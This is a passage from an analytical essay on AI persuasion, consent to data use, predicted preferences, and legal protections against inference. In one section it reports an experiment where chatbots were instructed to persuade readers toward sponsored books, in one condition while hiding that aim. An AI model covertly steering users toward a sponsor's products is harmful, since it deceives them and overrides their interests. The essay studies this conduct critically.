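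The argument assumes that an AI becomes much more persuasive when it knows whom it is talking to. A commonly cited figure comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as showing that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn an even chance into about 64%. But the experiment compared human debaters with GPT-4 that had demographic data about its opponent, so the figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had over humans without the data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also cites large studies in which tailored messages were little more persuasive than strong generic ones.

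Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personalization separately from other persuasion methods. Their 76,977 UK participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an LLM. Some of the LLMs were given the person's initial view and the reasons for it, and others were also trained on data about people's age, party and similar facts. On average, personalization increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points, and no personalization method added more than one point, whereas instructing a model to supply facts and evidence raised the shift from 8.3 points to 10.6. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

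The same emphasis on information was enough to beat experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited an AI to a debater's message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

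In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization, so each signature included consent to a use of personal data. Chats of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with chats about something unrelated. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause, who resemble Sheeran's "inclined abstainers", people who mean to do something and don't. Of eight strategies for getting signatures, supplying information was the least effective, and helping people plan how they would act was among the most effective.

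This suggests that predictions may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than what to say. A campaign that can identify its silent supporters could gain many more signatures by chatting with them than by carefully tailoring its chats with everyone else.

Tailoring an appeal to the wrong profile can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave people ten cents to keep or share among charities and showed them appeals, some matched to their age, gender, politics and religiosity. The matched appeals raised more money in one of two experiments. In the other, they brought no clear gain, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse. Data brokers' profiles and LLMs' guesses are often wrong, which may be one reason personalization helps so little in practice.

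Repeated use may change how people see an assistant more than personalization does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. Their feelings of closeness to the AI and views of its usefulness changed mainly through repeated use, with or without personalization. Personalization did affect how people shared information and responded to advice, and the effects varied with whether the AI's information about them came from a survey or from earlier chats.

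None of these experiments tested the effect of choosing when to persuade someone, which is central to the intention economy. The researchers also paid participants, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from strangers. An assistant that people already consult every day would not have this problem.

### When does influence defeat consent?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, showed how far an assistant can steer people's choices. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of ebooks to pick one from a real catalog, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

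| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to pick sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

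The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no better for the reader than the others, and about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. The persuasive chatbot therefore changed the choice of roughly 40% of people. The labels did not significantly reduce its effect. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% of participants noticed any bias.

It's harder to say whether these choices were less the readers' own. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third, so most of those who had kept a book still kept it after the disclosure. But people can come to like something because a skilled seller praised it, so their satisfaction does not show that the seller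 did not influence their judgment.

Consent is not valid if it depends on a lie or a threat, but it is valid if it follows from true and relevant reasons, even if an AI chose the reasons. Prediction creates harder cases between these. Suppose the store wants customers to share their health records. If it asks at a random moment, 5% agree, but it uses a model to pick moments when 20% agree. If everyone who would agree at a random moment would also agree at the chosen one, three-quarters of those who agree do so because of the timing.

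A model may pick a moment when a customer is likely to agree to share records, but the customer's reasons for agreeing can be very different. The customer may be asking the pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together, and sharing the records would help with the answer. Or the customer may be at the end of a long wait in the checkout line with a crying child, ready to tap anything to leave. The timing gives the first customer a reason to agree. It works on the second because that customer has stopped weighing reasons, so the second customer's agreement has a much weaker claim to be consent.

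The store may not know which of these its model has found, because the model was trained only on whether people said yes. Both customers would have seen the same notice and tapped the same button, so the store would have the same proof of consent for each. One rough test is whether customers would still agree if they knew why the store was asking them at that moment. The pharmacy customer probably would, but the tired parent might feel used. The test has limits, because the book experiment shows that influence can change what people are willing to defend afterwards.

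### Consent as a state of mind and as an act

A company that doesn't ask for consent raises a different problem. Suppose Tom borrows his neighbor's bicycle without asking because he correctly believes she is happy for him to use it. Philosophers disagree about whether she has consented.

On one account, consent is a state of mind, such as being willing to let someone do something. Words and clicks are only evidence of it, and an accurate forecast can be evidence too. If the neighbor is willing, Tom has her consent. On the other account, consent is an act that gives permission, much as making a promise creates an obligation. The neighbor has done nothing to give permission, so Tom doesn't have it, even if he is sure she is willing and she readily forgives him.

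If consent is only a state of mind, people cannot decide when to give it, and others can claim to have their consent without hearing from them. If it is only an act, a person who says yes out of fear or by mistake still counts as having consented. The GDPR combines the two accounts by requiring a clear action and a free, informed choice.

Even on the state-of-mind account, a forecast that Ana would agree if asked does not show that she is willing now, because she may never have thought about it. Also, if a company skips the question for a million customers who each have a 90% chance of agreeing, it will treat about 100,000 people as having consented when they would have refused, and it won't know which ones.

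In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point about John Rawls, whose theory of justice relies on what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In one example, a man who does not know what his painting is worth would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

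The reasons someone would have had for agreeing can still count. If a use of Ana's data would clearly help her, that benefit is an argument for it, but an agreement she never made adds nothing to the argument.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medicine offers the strongest case for acting on a prediction, because patients sometimes cannot say what they want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults cannot make their own decisions when doctors need them to. Few people have written an advance directive stating the treatment they would want. Relatives or other surrogates then usually try to choose as the patient would have, but in studies with hypothetical cases they mispredict the patient's choice about a third of the time. Many also find the responsibility very distressing.

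In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, and a statistical model would use the answers to estimate what a similar patient would choose. Doctors and relatives could treat the estimate as one input to their discussion, as a default that a surrogate may reject, or as a default that a surrogate may reject only for compelling reasons.

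Critics objected that decisions should reflect a patient's own values, which are hard to infer from age or religion. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning an LLM on a person's own emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding. A model based on demographics might predict that most women like her would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

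Nobody has finished and tested the LLM version. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point to a prototype that uses other machine-learning methods. Its predictions were correct up to 70.6% of the time, about as good as surrogates' or slightly better. Two of its developers had earlier doubted that LLMs could make such predictions. Earp and colleagues also suggest that 85% accuracy may be possible, citing the interview-based simulations of survey answers, but that adjusted figure is not directly comparable with surrogates' accuracy.

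Another objection is that a program cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we do not require this of relatives. A daughter who remembers her father saying he would refuse a ventilator can report it without understanding his reasons. Some patients may also care how others reach the decision, and object to a computer reading their old posts. The researchers would therefore make the tool voluntary and let people choose in advance which data it may use.

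None of these replies turns a prediction into consent. Suppose S had signed a directive refusing tube feeding, and a model trained on her later emails gave an 80% chance that she would want it. If both were only evidence of her state of mind, the newer evidence might outweigh the directive. Funer and Hempeler reject treating the directive as only evidence, drawing on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing, S described her wishes, but she also made a decision and gave her doctors an instruction.

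The act account seems right here. If doctors could set a directive aside whenever a model predicted a different choice, signing one would give people little control. But directives can be old, vague or unsuited to the situation, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead changes the care people receive. When a directive does not cover the case, surrogates have to guess what the patient would want, and a more accurate prediction would help them.

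It also matters what the model is meant to predict. Earp and colleagues say the aim should be treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led the patient to choose otherwise, as when terror of needles would have made someone refuse an intravenous drug. Giving the drug may be the kindest way to treat that patient while unconscious, but the model has not predicted consent, because the patient would have said no. If the same patient were awake and able to decide, doctors would have to accept the refusal.

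Patients who cannot speak are a special case because someone has to decide for them, and withholding treatment is also a decision. A store or a website can nearly always ask, and if it doesn't, it usually just doesn't use the data. Even in medicine, predictions may do more good before the patient loses the ability to decide. Some commentators discussed by Earp and colleagues suggest using the model to draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. The draft would save the patient work, and the patient's approval would give it authority.

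### Assistants that act before anyone asks

The same division of labor suits AI assistants. A program like the general user model described earlier might detect a wedding invitation, infer that its user needs a suit, and rent one. Whether this is useful depends on how much a right guess saves and how much a wrong one wastes. Suppose a draft email saves the user two minutes if wanted and takes 20 seconds to dismiss if not. Preparing one is worthwhile if the assistant is right more than one time in seven. If a correct guess about the suit saves the user $10 worth of time but a wrong one wastes $100, the assistant has to be right more than 90% of the time, far more often than current models correctly predict people's next actions.

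If the user never let the assistant spend money, it has no authority to rent the suit, even if it is 99% sure the user wants it and turns out to be right. The user can authorize spending in advance, for example by letting the assistant spend up to $50 on travel without asking. This is consent to a class of actions, and the assistant can use forecasts to choose among them. The assistant cannot use a forecast to extend the class, so permission to buy train tickets does not cover renting a suit.

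Errors about the person also matter. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had LLMs extract lasting facts about users from real conversations and asked human annotators to judge them. When the annotators were uncertain about a fact, the most common reason was that the model had generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Models also mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. An assistant that acted on such errors might buy a language course or send out a false résumé. In a small test, a program that flagged doubtful facts for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

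### Browsers that answer for their users

People get the same questions from cookie banners so often that many click whatever closes the window. Under the proposed Digital Omnibus, browsers would automatically send users' saved choices to websites.

ICLE, a research center that applies economics to technology law, warns that regulators might accept an automatic refusal from any browser but reject an automatic yes as too unspecific to be valid consent. ICLE wants people to be able to use these signals to give consent as well as refuse it.

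This imbalance exists partly because consent gives a website a permission it lacked. A website that needs consent may not use the data without it, so an automatic refusal leaves things as they were and does not have to meet any special conditions. A mistaken refusal is also easier to reverse than a mistaken yes, because the user can change the setting, whereas data a company has already shared may be impossible to recover.

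ICLE still has a point, because someone who decides to let news sites count their visitors has thought about it more than someone who clicks "accept" to reach an article. Setting a rule for a named purpose is an act, much like giving broad consent to medical research, and the law could reasonably accept it as consent if the purpose is narrow enough. Setting a rule to accept everything from everyone is also an act, but the user cannot know what it covers.

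| How the website gets its yes | If consent is a state of mind | If consent is an act |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads the request and agrees | Consent | Consent |
| The user clicks only to close the banner | Doubtful, since the user may be unwilling | An act, but not an informed one |
| The browser applies the user's own rule for that purpose | Consent while the user still holds that view | Consent, if the rule is specific enough |
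| The browser predicts a yes from past clicks | At most, evidence of consent | No consent |

A browser that predicted its user's answers could easily look like one that follows the user's settings, but nobody would have decided on the predicted yes. The prediction could also repeat the effects of earlier steering. Suppose a user accepted 90 of the last 100 requests because refusing took three more clicks each time. A model trained on that record would predict "yes" with high confidence, and the browser would accept the next request without showing it, even if the new website made refusing as easy as agreeing.

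## What could protect people where consent cannot?

Even people who read every notice cannot foresee what a company will later infer about them, or stop it from learning the same patterns from other customers. Scholars and lawmakers have therefore proposed protections that do not depend on consent. Some would require companies to justify their inferences or hold them accountable for the effects. Others would ban the inferences or prevent companies from obtaining them.

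### Justifying an inference in advance

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that inferences have "economy class" status because the law focuses on which data an organization uses rather than how it evaluates them. When they wrote in 2019, the EU Court of Justice had repeatedly told people who disputed an assessment to look to the laws of the field concerned. But a private company may not be subject to any such law. A right to contest its decision then does little, because there is no standard for judging the decision wrong.

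*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* proposes such a standard for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using one widely, an organization would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to its purpose, and that the method is statistically reliable. Marta's credit agency, for example, would have to disclose and defend its use of her clicking habits as a sign of creditworthiness. It could still experiment first, because the duty would apply only to widespread use.

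Germany once had a narrower rule of this kind. From 2010, its data protection law required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred them from basing a score on an address alone. That law is no longer in force, but it shows that a legislature can write such standards for at least one industry.

People could also contest an inference after it was made, even if no automated decision followed from it. If a company wrongly recorded that Jessie owned a home, proof would normally settle the matter. If it predicted that Jade would default within five years, she could add missing facts or argue that the data were irrelevant, but the company could keep its prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this because they want companies to remain free to judge their customers.

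Trade secrets seemed likely to be a serious obstacle because EU law defines them broadly enough to include customer profiles and forecasts. The Court of Justice has since reduced this problem by requiring companies to show disputed information to an authority or court. A company could likewise file its justification with a regulator without publishing its formula.

The workload is a bigger difficulty. A large retailer may infer hundreds of things about each customer, and a regulator that received a justification for each inference would probably read few of them. Limiting the duty to high-risk inferences would help, but the company would be the first to judge which ones qualify.

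Someone also has to decide which inferences are reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies should not weigh the harm against the benefit on their own, and they suggest outside review. A statistician can check a method's accuracy, but not whether a shopping basket is an acceptable basis for guessing that a marriage is failing. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that asking what users expect would not settle this either, because a practice can become common without becoming acceptable.

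### Regulating use and harm

The EU's strict protection of sensitive data can apply even to a bakery that delivers gluten-free bread, since an order may suggest a health condition. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, considers this approach unworkable because so much ordinary data hints at something sensitive that most organizations are already breaking the law. He argues that the law should instead match its protections to the harm and risk that a company creates by collecting, using or sharing data.

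Under this approach, the bakery could deliver its bread without special permission, but an insurer that bought the same customer list to raise premiums would face strict rules.

The weakness is that harm is harder to identify than a category of data. An inspector can tell whether a file contains a diagnosis, but the harm from an inference depends on who learns of it and what they do next. Some people never notice that they were harmed, for instance when a company did not show them a job advertisement. If regulators have to prove harm in each case, they will usually act too late. They could instead list uses they presume to be harmful, such as setting insurance premiums from grocery purchases. This would give companies fair warning, though a strict list would work much like a ban.

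### Banning particular inferences

The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and certain crime predictions, as well as some inferences about people. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or ways of walking, to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life.

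An employer cannot avoid the ban on emotion recognition by getting its staff to agree. This makes sense because workers can hardly refuse, and the Act's explanatory text lists the imbalance of power as one reason for the ban. Another is doubt about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain the limits of this ban, though the Court of Justice has the final word. A call center may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'. The Commission interprets "emotions" to include intentions, so an employer probably could not use a camera to guess from workers' faces who plans to quit. The ban covers only biometric data, which includes how an employee types but not what the employee writes.

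The other ban has a similar gap. It stops a social network from inferring users' sexual orientation from the faces in their photos to choose advertisements, but not from inferring it from their likes, as Kosinski and colleagues did in 2013. The GDPR may prohibit that.

A ban on certain inferences is easy to understand, and a regulator can enforce it without proving that anyone was harmed or that the inference was wrong. But lawmakers have to anticipate which inferences matter, and companies can often reach the same conclusion from data that the ban omits. A wider ban would cover more of these cases, but it would also block useful programs, such as one that detects signs of depression for a patient's doctor.

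Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is mostly legal in the EU but counts as high-risk. Lawmakers have postponed the duties this places on companies until 2 December 2027, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Making developers defend predictions

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to "predictive optimization" as a whole, by which they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants according to a model's forecast of their first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score.

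They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight especially consequential systems, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and life insurance. They found concrete or partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. Some of these flaws, such as labels that measure the wrong thing and different error rates for different groups, also appear in the audits of crime prediction.

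Another flaw is that an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could set high bail or help the defendant get there. Higher bail may itself make reoffending more likely. Predictions also change how people behave. Under a proposed US score, donated kidneys would have gone to the patients who stood to gain the most years of life. Critics objected that patients would have less reason to look after their kidneys, since losing them younger would improve their chance of a transplant.

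Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer. Critics now usually have to prove harm after a system is in use, often without access to the data. The proposal would shift the burden of proof to developers, who have the data.

The main objection is that the alternatives may be worse. Judges are inconsistent, and officials often write eligibility rules by intuition and never test them. Wang and colleagues reply that simple formulas that people can understand and calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. That is a good argument against complex models, but it weakens their definition of "predictive optimization". The formula that matched COMPAS using only age and past convictions would fall outside that definition if someone wrote it by hand, even though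 courts could use it in the same way and it would make similar mistakes.

The evidence for a general presumption is also limited. Wang and colleagues picked the eight systems for their importance, and for the life insurance tool they had only partial evidence of each flaw. Still, asking developers to justify a system does not stop them from building a good one. Wang and colleagues would ask less of low-stakes systems, such as one that shows travel deals to people it predicts may want a vacation.

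### Duties of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin wants the law to treat online companies somewhat like doctors and lawyers, who may not use what they learn about clients against them. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes his definition of an "information fiduciary" as a person or business that has "taken on special duties" toward someone because of their relationship. These duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty would cover conclusions companies draw about users, including ones nobody foresaw when the user signed up. If the law made the duties mandatory, users could not sign them away by clicking "agree".

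The idea could apply to AI assistants too. In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) argued that lawmakers should demand more loyalty, care and confidentiality as people become more exposed to LLMs. Someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce is in much the same position as a client, and the company behind the chatbot could profit from what they said.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt the comparison between online platforms and doctors. A doctor does not normally earn more by distracting patients, whereas a social network that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer and reveal more. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes their view that Balkin's model would solve "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by weakening the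 duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary law. Khan and Pozen also fear that the model would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' size and business models.

The conflict with shareholders seems manageable, since companies already have to obey safety laws that reduce their profits, and a statute could say that users come first. The concern about business models is harder to answer. A duty of loyalty that ruled out all profiling for advertisements would end much of the industry, so courts would hesitate to read a vague duty that way, but a duty that allowed most profiling would change little. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* therefore treats Balkin's idea mainly as a model for detailed legislation, and notes that no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary under judge-made law.

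### Deciding together

None of these proposals gives the people affected a vote. Viljoen favors collective decisions about data because one person's choice affects others, as Adam's tattoo photo affected Ben. Ana's refusal to join the diabetes program barely changed what the store could learn, but a decision binding all 10,000 members could have stopped the store from using their records to find other diabetics.

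Unions are the most practical example. They have members, elections and bargaining power. The European Commission's guidelines say that collective agreements may protect workers against emotion recognition more strictly than the AI Act does. A union can also bargain over inferences from emails or delivery times, which the Act's ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover.

Customers and website users usually have none of these. Someone would have to decide who sits on a body that represents them, and most of them would probably give it little attention. A majority could approve an inference that harms only a few people, so the body would need a rule to protect minorities. It would also have to include people whose data the company never collected but whom its model will score.

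### Keeping the calculation on the person's device

A technical limit can protect people without a regulator or a vote. A company could send its model to a person's phone instead of collecting and scoring the person's records itself. The phone would calculate the scores from records stored there and choose which offers to display, and the company would never receive the scores. An assistant that needs its user's plans could likewise keep them on the device.

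Scoring people on their own devices works best for data that begin there, such as searches, messages and movements. A store already has its own sales records, so it would also have to stop linking them to names or delete the details quickly. A user's response to an offer can also reveal the score. Suppose 3% of customers are pregnant, and 20% of them use a crib coupon, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. A customer who uses the coupon then has about a 55% chance of being pregnant, and the store can record the purchase.

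Local calculation also does not prevent manipulation. Wachter and Mittelstadt mention a shopping cart that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it, without identifying the customer. Such a cart could still steer a tired parent toward expensive snacks. A phone that keeps its owner's data on the device could do the same if the seller designed its software.

### A retailer that infers a pregnancy

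Suppose a store uses its baby shower registry to find other pregnant customers, as Target did. It has a million women with loyalty cards, 3% of whom are pregnant. Its model flags 60% of the pregnant women and 1% of the rest. Of the 27,700 women flagged, about 65% are pregnant.

The store mails each of them coupons for cribs. One recipient, Nora, is pregnant and has told nobody, and her mother opens the envelope. When Nora joined the loyalty program, she ticked a box allowing offers related to "health and life events", so the store believes it has her consent.

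| Protection | Would the envelope still have arrived? |
|---|---|
| Justification before use | Probably not, if an outsider had to approve it |
| Right to contest the inference | Yes, because Nora learns of it too late |
| Rules on harmful uses | Not if the rules listed this use in advance |
| The AI Act's two bans | Yes |
| Burden of proof on developers | Probably |
| Duty of loyalty | Perhaps not, if the store feared a lawsuit |
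| Vote by customers | Uncertain |
| Scoring on Nora's phone | No |

The AI Act's bans do not cover this case, because the store used purchase data rather than biometric data, Nora is a customer rather than an employee, and pregnancy is not on the list of traits. Wang and colleagues' proposal would probably not help either, because pregnancy is a present condition and a coupon looks like a low-stakes decision, even though what the envelope revealed caused harm.

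A duty of confidentiality fits that harm better, but a court might not impose one on a supermarket, which is not much like a doctor. Even if it did, the store could hide the crib coupons among offers for lawn mowers. Nora's mother might then notice nothing, but the store would still hold the inference, and Nora would be less likely to discover it. A vote could also go against Nora, because 97% of the customers are not pregnant and many of them like discounts.

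If the scoring had run on Nora's phone, her mother would not have seen the offer unless they shared the phone. The flag would also have stayed out of the store's files, at least until Nora used a coupon. But a store has little reason to choose this design unless the law rewards or requires it.

An outside reviewer could have stopped the mailing by weighing its benefits against its harms. About 9,700 of the flagged women were not pregnant, and some of them may have recently miscarried or been trying to conceive for years. The benefits were only some extra crib sales and a discount for women who wanted one. The reviewer could have objected even if the model was accurate, since a correct prediction harmed Nora.

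A ban on inferring pregnancy for marketing would have produced the same result more cheaply. With an exception for women who sign up for baby offers, the store would lose little. It might try to avoid the ban by calling its list "customers interested in home furnishings", but a regulator could check by surveying a sample of the women on the list. If about 65% were pregnant, compared with 3% of all women with cards, the store would still be targeting pregnancy.
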